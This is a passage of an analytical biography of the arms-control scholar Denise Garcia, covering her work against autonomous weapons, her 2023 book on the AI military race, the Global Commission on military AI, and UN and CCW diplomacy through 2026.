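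The scientists could speak with authority about feasibility but had no special knowledge of whether states would observe a ban. In their letter, they called for a ban only on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, while ICRAC and the Campaign wanted to cover defensive ones as well. Garcia notes the difference but does not settle it. In one passage she recommends a treaty against lethal autonomous technologies in general, and in her conclusion she adopts the scientists' narrower wording.

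She also counts ICRAC among the epistemic communities whose views support her concept. The author's note discloses that she is its vice-chair, so ICRAC's agreement is not independent support for her position.

#### Does existing law suffice?

Near the start of the article, Garcia writes that the new technologies have not yet created "a gaping legal hole" and that existing law "may suffice". Near the end, she writes that current law "is not enough" for autonomous systems or cyber attacks. These statements are hard to reconcile. Her most defensible position between the two is that existing law applies to the new weapons, but how it applies is unclear, so states should settle that before anyone uses them. This is a good argument for more precise rules, but to justify a ban she also needs the moral objection to letting machines decide to kill.

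### The case against a ban

Garcia also cites Waxman and Anderson's 2013 essay against a ban for the view that existing law is sufficient in principle. According to the essay's subtitle, they proposed relying on the laws of war instead.

The New Republic's *Armed Robots* makes a moral case for the same side. It argues that states should use the least harmful means of war, which may some day include autonomous weapons, and that it would be wrong to ban research before knowing how much automation might reduce the harm. It allows for special regulation and dismisses the trigger-pulling robot soldier as a cartoon that the United States never wanted.

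Given the uncertainty, Garcia thinks that those who want the weapons should have to prove them safe, while The New Republic puts the burden of proof on those who would forbid them. A post on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, observed at the time that both camps had "more speculation than facts" and that many of their claims could not be tested without data or precedent.

Garcia's position is stronger where a mistake would be hard to reverse. Once many armies rely on autonomous weapons, they will have more to give up under a ban, and in the cases she studied, the largest military powers were reluctant to give up arms they already used. However, a ban on development would also stop research that might make weapons better at distinguishing civilians from combatants, and on this point the opposing position is stronger. Both points are compatible with a treaty that permits research and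 some defensive systems but forbids attacks on people without human control.

### ICRAC and Garcia's place in it

ICRAC is a non-governmental organisation, not a UN body, despite its name. Sharkey, Asaro, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosopher Robert Sparrow founded it in 2009. It later co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began its public work in 2013. ICRAC's members include roboticists, lawyers, social scientists and campaigners.

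ICRAC's mission statement has wider aims than the Campaign. Besides a prohibition on armed autonomous systems, the group wants states to discuss limits on the range and weapons of remotely controlled ones. It also proposes bans on nuclear-armed unmanned systems and on robot weapons in space.

Much of ICRAC's work takes place around the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. ICRAC has no vote there, but it delivers statements and writes papers for the delegates. In November 2017 it gave them a list of frequently asked questions, starting with what AI is. For the April 2018 session, Sharkey wrote ICRAC's guidelines on human control of weapons, drawing on research into how people supervise machines. In March 2019 ICRAC welcomed a shift among states from defining the technology to discussing how people should control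 it. Garcia had taken a similar approach in 2016. A paper by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini on what makes such control "meaningful" followed in August 2019.

Garcia was a member of ICRAC by 20 April 2015, when the Graduate Institute described her as one, and vice-chair by the time the 2016 article appeared. One version of ICRAC's members page lists her as vice-chair and Sharkey as chair. Another lists Asaro as chair, Sharkey as emeritus chair and Garcia as an ordinary member. The second version must be the later one, since Asaro was still a vice-chair in August 2019. It matches ICRAC's description of its leadership, which names Altmann, Elke Schwarz and Lucy Suchman as vice-chairs.

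Garcia is therefore no longer vice-chair, although her Northeastern faculty page still lists the post. It is less clear when she left it. The author's note to her 2023 book, *The AI Military Race*, still includes the post, but such notes often repeat older biographies. The Global Commission's biography of her and Doha Forum's *Prof. Denise Garcia* both omit it.

Garcia was less visible in ICRAC's diplomacy than the title suggests. ICRAC names Sharkey, Schwarz, Asaro and Roser Martínez Quirante as the speakers for its statements at the CCW in 2018 and 2019. Asaro and Matthew Bolton spoke at the UN consultations of May 2025. Garcia contributed mainly in print during these years, bringing the group's arguments to scholars of international relations and to readers of *Foreign Affairs*.

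She also had a role closer to governments, as a member from 2017 to 2022 of the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, the Berlin-based group that advised the Geneva talks. According to Doha Forum, she also belonged to the autonomous weapons group of an ethics initiative run by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. For much of this time she was advising on what rules states might accept while helping to lead ICRAC, which had already settled its own position.

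### The Geneva talks up to 2022

The CCW held three informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016 and began formal talks in 2017, according to Human Rights Watch. Garcia counted 54 member organisations in the campaign in April 2015 and 93 in April 2019, by which time 30 governments supported a ban. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had also called for a ban at the Paris Peace Forum in 2018.

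Delegates to the CCW did not get as far as drafting a ban. Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger* attributes this to opposition from the United States, Russia and a few others. The US government argued that its policy already kept military personnel in control and that premature regulation could hold back valuable AI research. The CCW works by consensus, so a few objectors could block a ban. The talks adjourned in December 2021 without an agreement to regulate the weapons.

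Garcia's earlier cases suggest that states can get around such a deadlock by moving the negotiations to a forum where a few states cannot block them. By the end of 2022, no government had started a comparable process toward a treaty on autonomous weapons, and the negotiations she had expected in 2015 had not begun.

Opinion among states had still shifted. In October 2022, 70 countries, including the United States, acknowledged at the UN that autonomy in weapons raises "serious concerns" (Human Rights Watch, *Should lethal autonomous weapons be banned?*, 2022). Under Garcia's theory, this would indicate that the weapons were losing legitimacy, but a government could sign the statement without giving up any weapon or research programme.

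## The AI Military Race and present roles

While the Geneva talks stalled, Garcia argued more broadly against military competition. In 2020 and 2021 she wrote about military budgets, rivalry over AI, the law of shared areas such as the oceans, and the meaning of security. In her third book, *The AI Military Race* (2023), she applies these ideas to autonomous weapons.

### From military budgets to humanity's security

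Garcia's faculty page lists a 2020 article in *Nature* that called for redirecting military budgets to climate change and pandemics. In *You Can't Bomb the Virus!*, Garcia (2021) similarly argued that governments stockpile expensive weapons instead of protecting their populations, an argument that was easy to defend during a pandemic. But she overstated her case when she wrote that weapons could not tackle any of the existential dangers facing nations in this century. Less than a year later, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, whose survival as a state came to depend on its arms.

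In 2021, a US government commission urged rapid AI development to stay competitive with Russia and China. In response, Garcia (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Wars*, called this "an outdated story line" and asked the United States to lead instead as the "champion state" for AI that serves the common good. She was returning to an appeal for American leadership that she had dropped from her article on killer robots two years earlier.

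That May, Garcia (2021), in *Stop the emerging AI cold war*, compared the contest to the nuclear arms race, which had produced 70,000 warheads, of which 13,100 remained. She considered AI riskier in one respect, because civilians already use it everywhere and an army can use the same drone or night-vision software. Toda Peace Institute's *Stop the Emerging AI Cold War* (2021) summarises her closing argument that the United States and China are both vulnerable to a warming climate and should not rush towards confrontation. The nuclear comparison supports her case against a race, but it is less useful for working out how to stop one, because inspectors cannot count software as they can warheads.

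In *Global commons law*, Garcia (2021) turned to areas that no state owns: the high seas and seabed, Antarctica, the atmosphere and outer space. In the shorter *Protecting the Planet's Commons*, Garcia (2021) argues that the law of these areas gives rights and duties to individuals and humanity, not to states. This overstates the case because the treaties on Antarctica and outer space are agreements between states that impose duties on them. The more useful lesson for weapons is that states accepted limits in both places before they had much to give up there. Limits on military AI lack that advantage because armies already own the machines it runs on.

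The book's idea of "humanity's security" also dates from 2021, when Garcia built it from two older ideas in *Warming to a New Definition and Call for Global Action*. National security protects the state, mainly against armed attack, while human security protects individuals, including from poverty and other dangers that armies cannot stop. Humanity's security adds that the safety of people in one country depends on people in all the others, so governments must pool resources and act before harm occurs.

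Her main examples are climate change and COVID-19. She notes that disasters displaced 24 million people in 2019, while armed conflict displaced 7 million, and concludes that governments have their priorities wrong. The comparison is crude because it leaves out deaths and how long people were displaced.

Garcia also uses the UN Security Council to show that official ideas of security can change. In 1991, Resolution 688 treated the flight of Kurds from northern Iraq as a threat to international peace, and the Council later authorised large peacekeeping operations for humanitarian purposes. However, the Council's permanent members had to allow that change, and they include the states with the most to lose from new limits on military AI.

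### The three concepts of the 2023 book

An early biography at the Toda Peace Institute gives the book's working title as *When A.I. Kills*. The published subtitle is *Common Good Governance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, and common good governance is the book's main concept. According to the definition quoted in Global Policy's *Book Review*, it arises when governments and other bodies combine their efforts to create "global public goods" for the benefit of all peoples. A public good, such as an intact ozone layer, benefits even those who did nothing to provide it. Garcia told Northeastern Global News that the world needs new public goods, including a framework to govern AI and agreed rules on its military use.

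Each state is tempted to let others provide public goods. The temptation is greater with disarmament, because a state that keeps its weapons while its rivals give theirs up also gains an advantage. According to Northeastern University, Garcia's book draws on the bans on nuclear and chemical weapons, limits to nuclear testing, and cooperation over outer space, the ozone layer, the Arctic, Antarctica and the oceans. The ozone precedent is weaker than some of the others, because a country that went on using ozone-destroying chemicals gained no power over its neighbours. The chemical weapons ban is a closer parallel, since governments gave up a weapon that a rival might secretly keep and relied on inspections to reassure each other.

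"Transnational networked cooperation" is Garcia's name for the way such goods come about. It has five requirements:

- authoritative knowledge about the problem
- precautionary rules
- epistemic communities, the expert groups she had written about in 2016
- transnational networks of campaigners
- cooperation that promotes a sense of urgency

Most of the list comes from her earlier work, and urgency is the main addition. The list omits the champion state, which was central to her 2015 model. This suits the case of autonomous weapons, where no government had played Canada's or Norway's part, but it means that all five requirements concern the people who press for a rule rather than the states that would have to obey it. By 2023 the campaign against killer robots had expert support, an international network and considerable urgency, but formal treaty negotiations had not begun, so the five requirements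 may be necessary for a treaty but are not sufficient.

The third concept, humanity's security, is the goal. Garcia judges military AI by its effects on people everywhere and on future generations, not by the advantage it gives one state.

### What the book opposes

Garcia objects to "the delegation of decisions to target and to kill" to an algorithm, but not to autonomy or computing in armed forces as such. On this view, an army may let a drone navigate by itself but not choose whom to attack. She calls for a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons and argues that without one, military AI will weaken international law and the stability that depends on it.

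In the interview about the book, Garcia went further, saying, "Simply put, AI should not be trusted to make decisions about warfare." Taken literally, this would rule out automatic missile defence, which has only seconds to respond, so the book's narrower objection is easier to defend.

Garcia also responded to the American position that rigorous testing and design can let people use AI in deciding to kill. She said this "looks good on paper" but that algorithms are unlikely to cope with the complexity of war. She repeated her 2016 concern that there may be nobody to hold responsible when software makes the choice.

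Allison Pytlak, who directs the cyber programme at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reviewed the book for Global Policy in 2024. She calls it a significant contribution and praises its clear explanations of law and of human control. She particularly values Garcia's experience inside the negotiations and campaigns, which few academic books can draw on. She also values the book's use of precedents from other fields, having taken a similar approach in her own study of accountability in cyberspace.

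Pytlak has three criticisms of the book. Readers who want a wider study of AI in armed forces may find its focus on autonomous weapons limiting. Garcia repeats some arguments and sometimes presents the same concept in different ways, which can make the book hard to follow. New events may also make the book outdated. The second criticism matters most because the book proposes three new concepts, and other scholars can test a concept only if its meaning stays fixed.

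Pytlak once served on the steering committee of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, whose work the book highlights, and she agrees with its aim, so her review is not neutral. She says Garcia acknowledges opposing views and explains them "to some extent". A reviewer who doubted that a ban could work would probably have asked for more on verification and on why the major powers would join.

### The Global Commission

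The Dutch foreign ministry launched the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in 2023. HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, runs the Commission's secretariat. According to GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the Commission's task was to connect the separate groups working on military AI and to recommend practical steps to states, armed forces and industry. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired it. Garcia was one of the 17 other commissioners, along with the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh and the political scientist Michael Horowitz. A separate group of 31 experts advised the commissioners.

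From July 2024, the commissioners met in North America, East Asia, Southern Africa, the Middle East and Europe. They also took part in the second REAIM summit in Seoul that September, where more than 60 countries endorsed a Blueprint for Action. In *World leaders want to rein in military AI applications*, Garcia told Northeastern Global News that she had played "a very active role" in shaping the draft. The article describes the aim as keeping people "in the loop" rather than banning the technology outright. This fits the book's distinction between autonomy and the decision to kill, but in Seoul Garcia also spoke of clearing up myths that were delaying a new treaty.

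The Commission published its report on 24 September 2025 and presented it at the UN three weeks later, according to UNODA's *Responsible by Design* (2025). Garcia contributed more than most to this joint work, as one of eight commissioners who led or co-led its workstreams and one of five on the drafting committee. Sofia Romansky, the project coordinator, was responsible for writing the text. Defence ministries in Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and Spain were among those that sent comments during the drafting.

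"Responsibility by design", the report's main idea, means building legal and ethical compliance into a system from the start of development and into the armed forces that use it. The five core recommendations are:

1. Anchor military AI in ethical principles and international law, with detailed guidance on which uses are unlawful.
2. Agree, at a legally binding level, that people will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.
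3. Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life, with training and rigorous testing.
4. Set up a permanent dialogue among states, industry and civil society, which could grow out of a yearly REAIM meeting.
5. Create an expert network to share knowledge and help states build their own capacity.

The nuclear recommendation is the most specific and the least consistent. Its heading specifies a legally binding agreement, but under its explanation "national policy declarations" would be enough, and a later government could withdraw those.

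None of the five core recommendations calls for a treaty on autonomous weapons, the main demand of Garcia's book. The difference reflects the report's membership as well as its scope, which runs from logistics to nuclear command. The report was also meant to offer advice that any state could follow, whatever its starting point. That makes the recommendations easier to accept, but most of them would have states improve their procedures without giving up a weapon.

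### Software that advises commanders

Garcia advises the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm and wrote a chapter for its yearly risk report, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Garcia, 2026). The chapter is mainly about decision-support systems, which analyse intelligence and recommend actions to a commander, who formally decides. The book's objection to delegating the decision to kill therefore does not directly apply. The danger Garcia describes is that a person still makes the decision but has too little time or understanding to exercise real judgement.

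Garcia begins by arguing that when one side processes information faster, its adversary has to keep up, and both have less time to notice mistakes. Commanders may then follow the software's recommendation because a detailed human analysis would take too long. In a crisis between nuclear powers, leaders might authorise a pre-emptive response before they understood the situation.

Garcia expects competition to use up the time that faster analysis saves. Supporters of these systems can reply that faster analysis should give commanders more time to think, which would be true if armies spent the saved time on deliberation. Garcia's expectation is plausible in a battle between equals, but less so when one side is under no pressure to act.

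She considers nuclear command the most serious case and describes three dangers. AI could weaken deterrence by helping an enemy threaten the forces a state needs for retaliation. It could also expose command networks to cyber attack and cause false alarms in early warning systems. The Commission's nuclear recommendation covers only the final authorisation, so it would leave much of this danger in place. For example, a president could follow the recommendation and still launch missiles because of a false warning from an AI system.

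The "accountability gap" is the difficulty of deciding who is responsible when an AI system contributes to unlawful harm. According to Garcia, it exists even with a person in charge because people tend to trust a machine's output too readily, and because the reasoning of many machine-learning systems is opaque even when they perform well in tests. The commander may therefore have had no good way to question the system's advice, and the programmers did not choose the target.

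Garcia proposes transparency, confidence-building measures between states, legal accountability, technical safeguards and oversight that includes more than governments. She also adopts the Commission's proposals for responsibility by design and a permanent dialogue. The chapter covers the range of military AI better than the book does, which answers Pytlak's main reservation, but its remedies are less definite. In the book, she asks states for a treaty against a particular act, whereas in the chapter she offers no rule for how much time or information a commander must have. Such a rule would address her concern about speed more directly than another forum would.

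### Diplomacy from 2023 to 2026

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. Klare (2024) reports in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* that on 2 December 2024 the Assembly ordered informal talks in New York. Officials from 96 countries attended the talks in May 2025, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). The Assembly also passed a separate resolution, 79/239, on military AI in general.

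Garcia's chapter gives 164 votes for the 2023 resolution and 165 for Resolution 79/239, and dates the latter vote to 6 November 2024. Both counts come from the First Committee, where UN members vote on disarmament drafts before the General Assembly does. GC REAIM's *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* dates the Assembly's adoption of 79/239 to 24 December. In the Assembly, 152 states voted for the first resolution and 159 for the second. These majorities were still overwhelming, so the error does not affect her argument.

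The REAIM summits lost support in 2026. Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña on 4–5 February, and HCSS (2026) describes its aim as turning principles into practice. Officials from 85 countries came, but the United States and China declined to sign a non-binding 20-point declaration, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). The United States had endorsed the Seoul text less than 18 months before. A summit text from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs took note of the Commission's report, a diplomatic acknowledgement that does not commit anyone to the report's recommendations.

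Garcia spoke in A Coruña on a panel about the report, which the programme from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) describes as a "connector" between efforts to govern military AI. heise online's *Artificial Intelligence* contrasts the modest hopes for the summit, such as a database of incidents involving military AI, with her warning that states must draw "a hard red line" against using AI in certain decisions. Her position was firmer than the summit's voluntary approach.

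In Geneva, meanwhile, government experts had spent three years drafting the elements of a possible agreement. The draft combined prohibitions with regulations. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a paragraph on human control that required:

- a responsible chain of command able to assess whether an attack is lawful
- limits on targets, area, duration and the number of attacks
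- assurance that only a person can change the mission
- a way to deactivate the weapon

These terms are more precise than "meaningful human control" was in 2015, and an army could write them into its procedures. Human Rights Watch still wanted the prohibitions to cover weapons that target people.

The experts finished early on 5 September 2026. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that 128 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons. The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so the figure means only that no country blocked the text, not that all of them wanted a treaty. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down" but counted a record number of states in favour of negotiating binding rules.

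Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that negotiations begin. They resembled the core group from several regions in Garcia's 2015 model. About 100 countries backed binding rules when the parties met that November, but Reuters (2026) reported that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed such rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop autonomous weapons.

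The meeting ended on 21 November with a compromise. States will "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028, according to ABC News, but they left open whether it will be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while campaigners saw it as two more years of delay. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to start by the end of 2026.

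The states that want a treaty could still take it to the General Assembly, as Mexico and others did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. Garcia mentions this route in her chapter and notes that the major military powers might stay out. For now, the supporters have accepted two more years in a forum where any one of those powers can block the result.

### Advisory roles

Garcia's biographies differ on some of her posts. HCSS lists her work with the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) as finished, while her faculty page presents it as current. HCSS is more reliable here because the faculty page also still lists her old ICRAC title. Global Challenges Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence* confirms that she advises the foundation. The table omits start and end dates that the biographies do not give.

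| Role | Dates | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Observer and adviser at UN meetings on autonomous weapons | From 2014 | Last described as continuing in 2021 |
| ICRAC | Member by April 2015; vice-chair by 2016 | Member; no longer vice-chair |
| International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons | 2017–2022 | Former |
| Research board, Toda Peace Institute, Tokyo | 2020–2023 | Former |
| IEEE ethics initiative, autonomous weapons group | Undated | Former, according to HCSS |
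| Global Commission on military AI | Commissioner by September 2024 | Represented it in February 2026 |
| Research board, Institute for Economics and Peace, Sydney | Undated | Current |
| Adviser, Global Challenges Foundation, Stockholm | Undated | Current |
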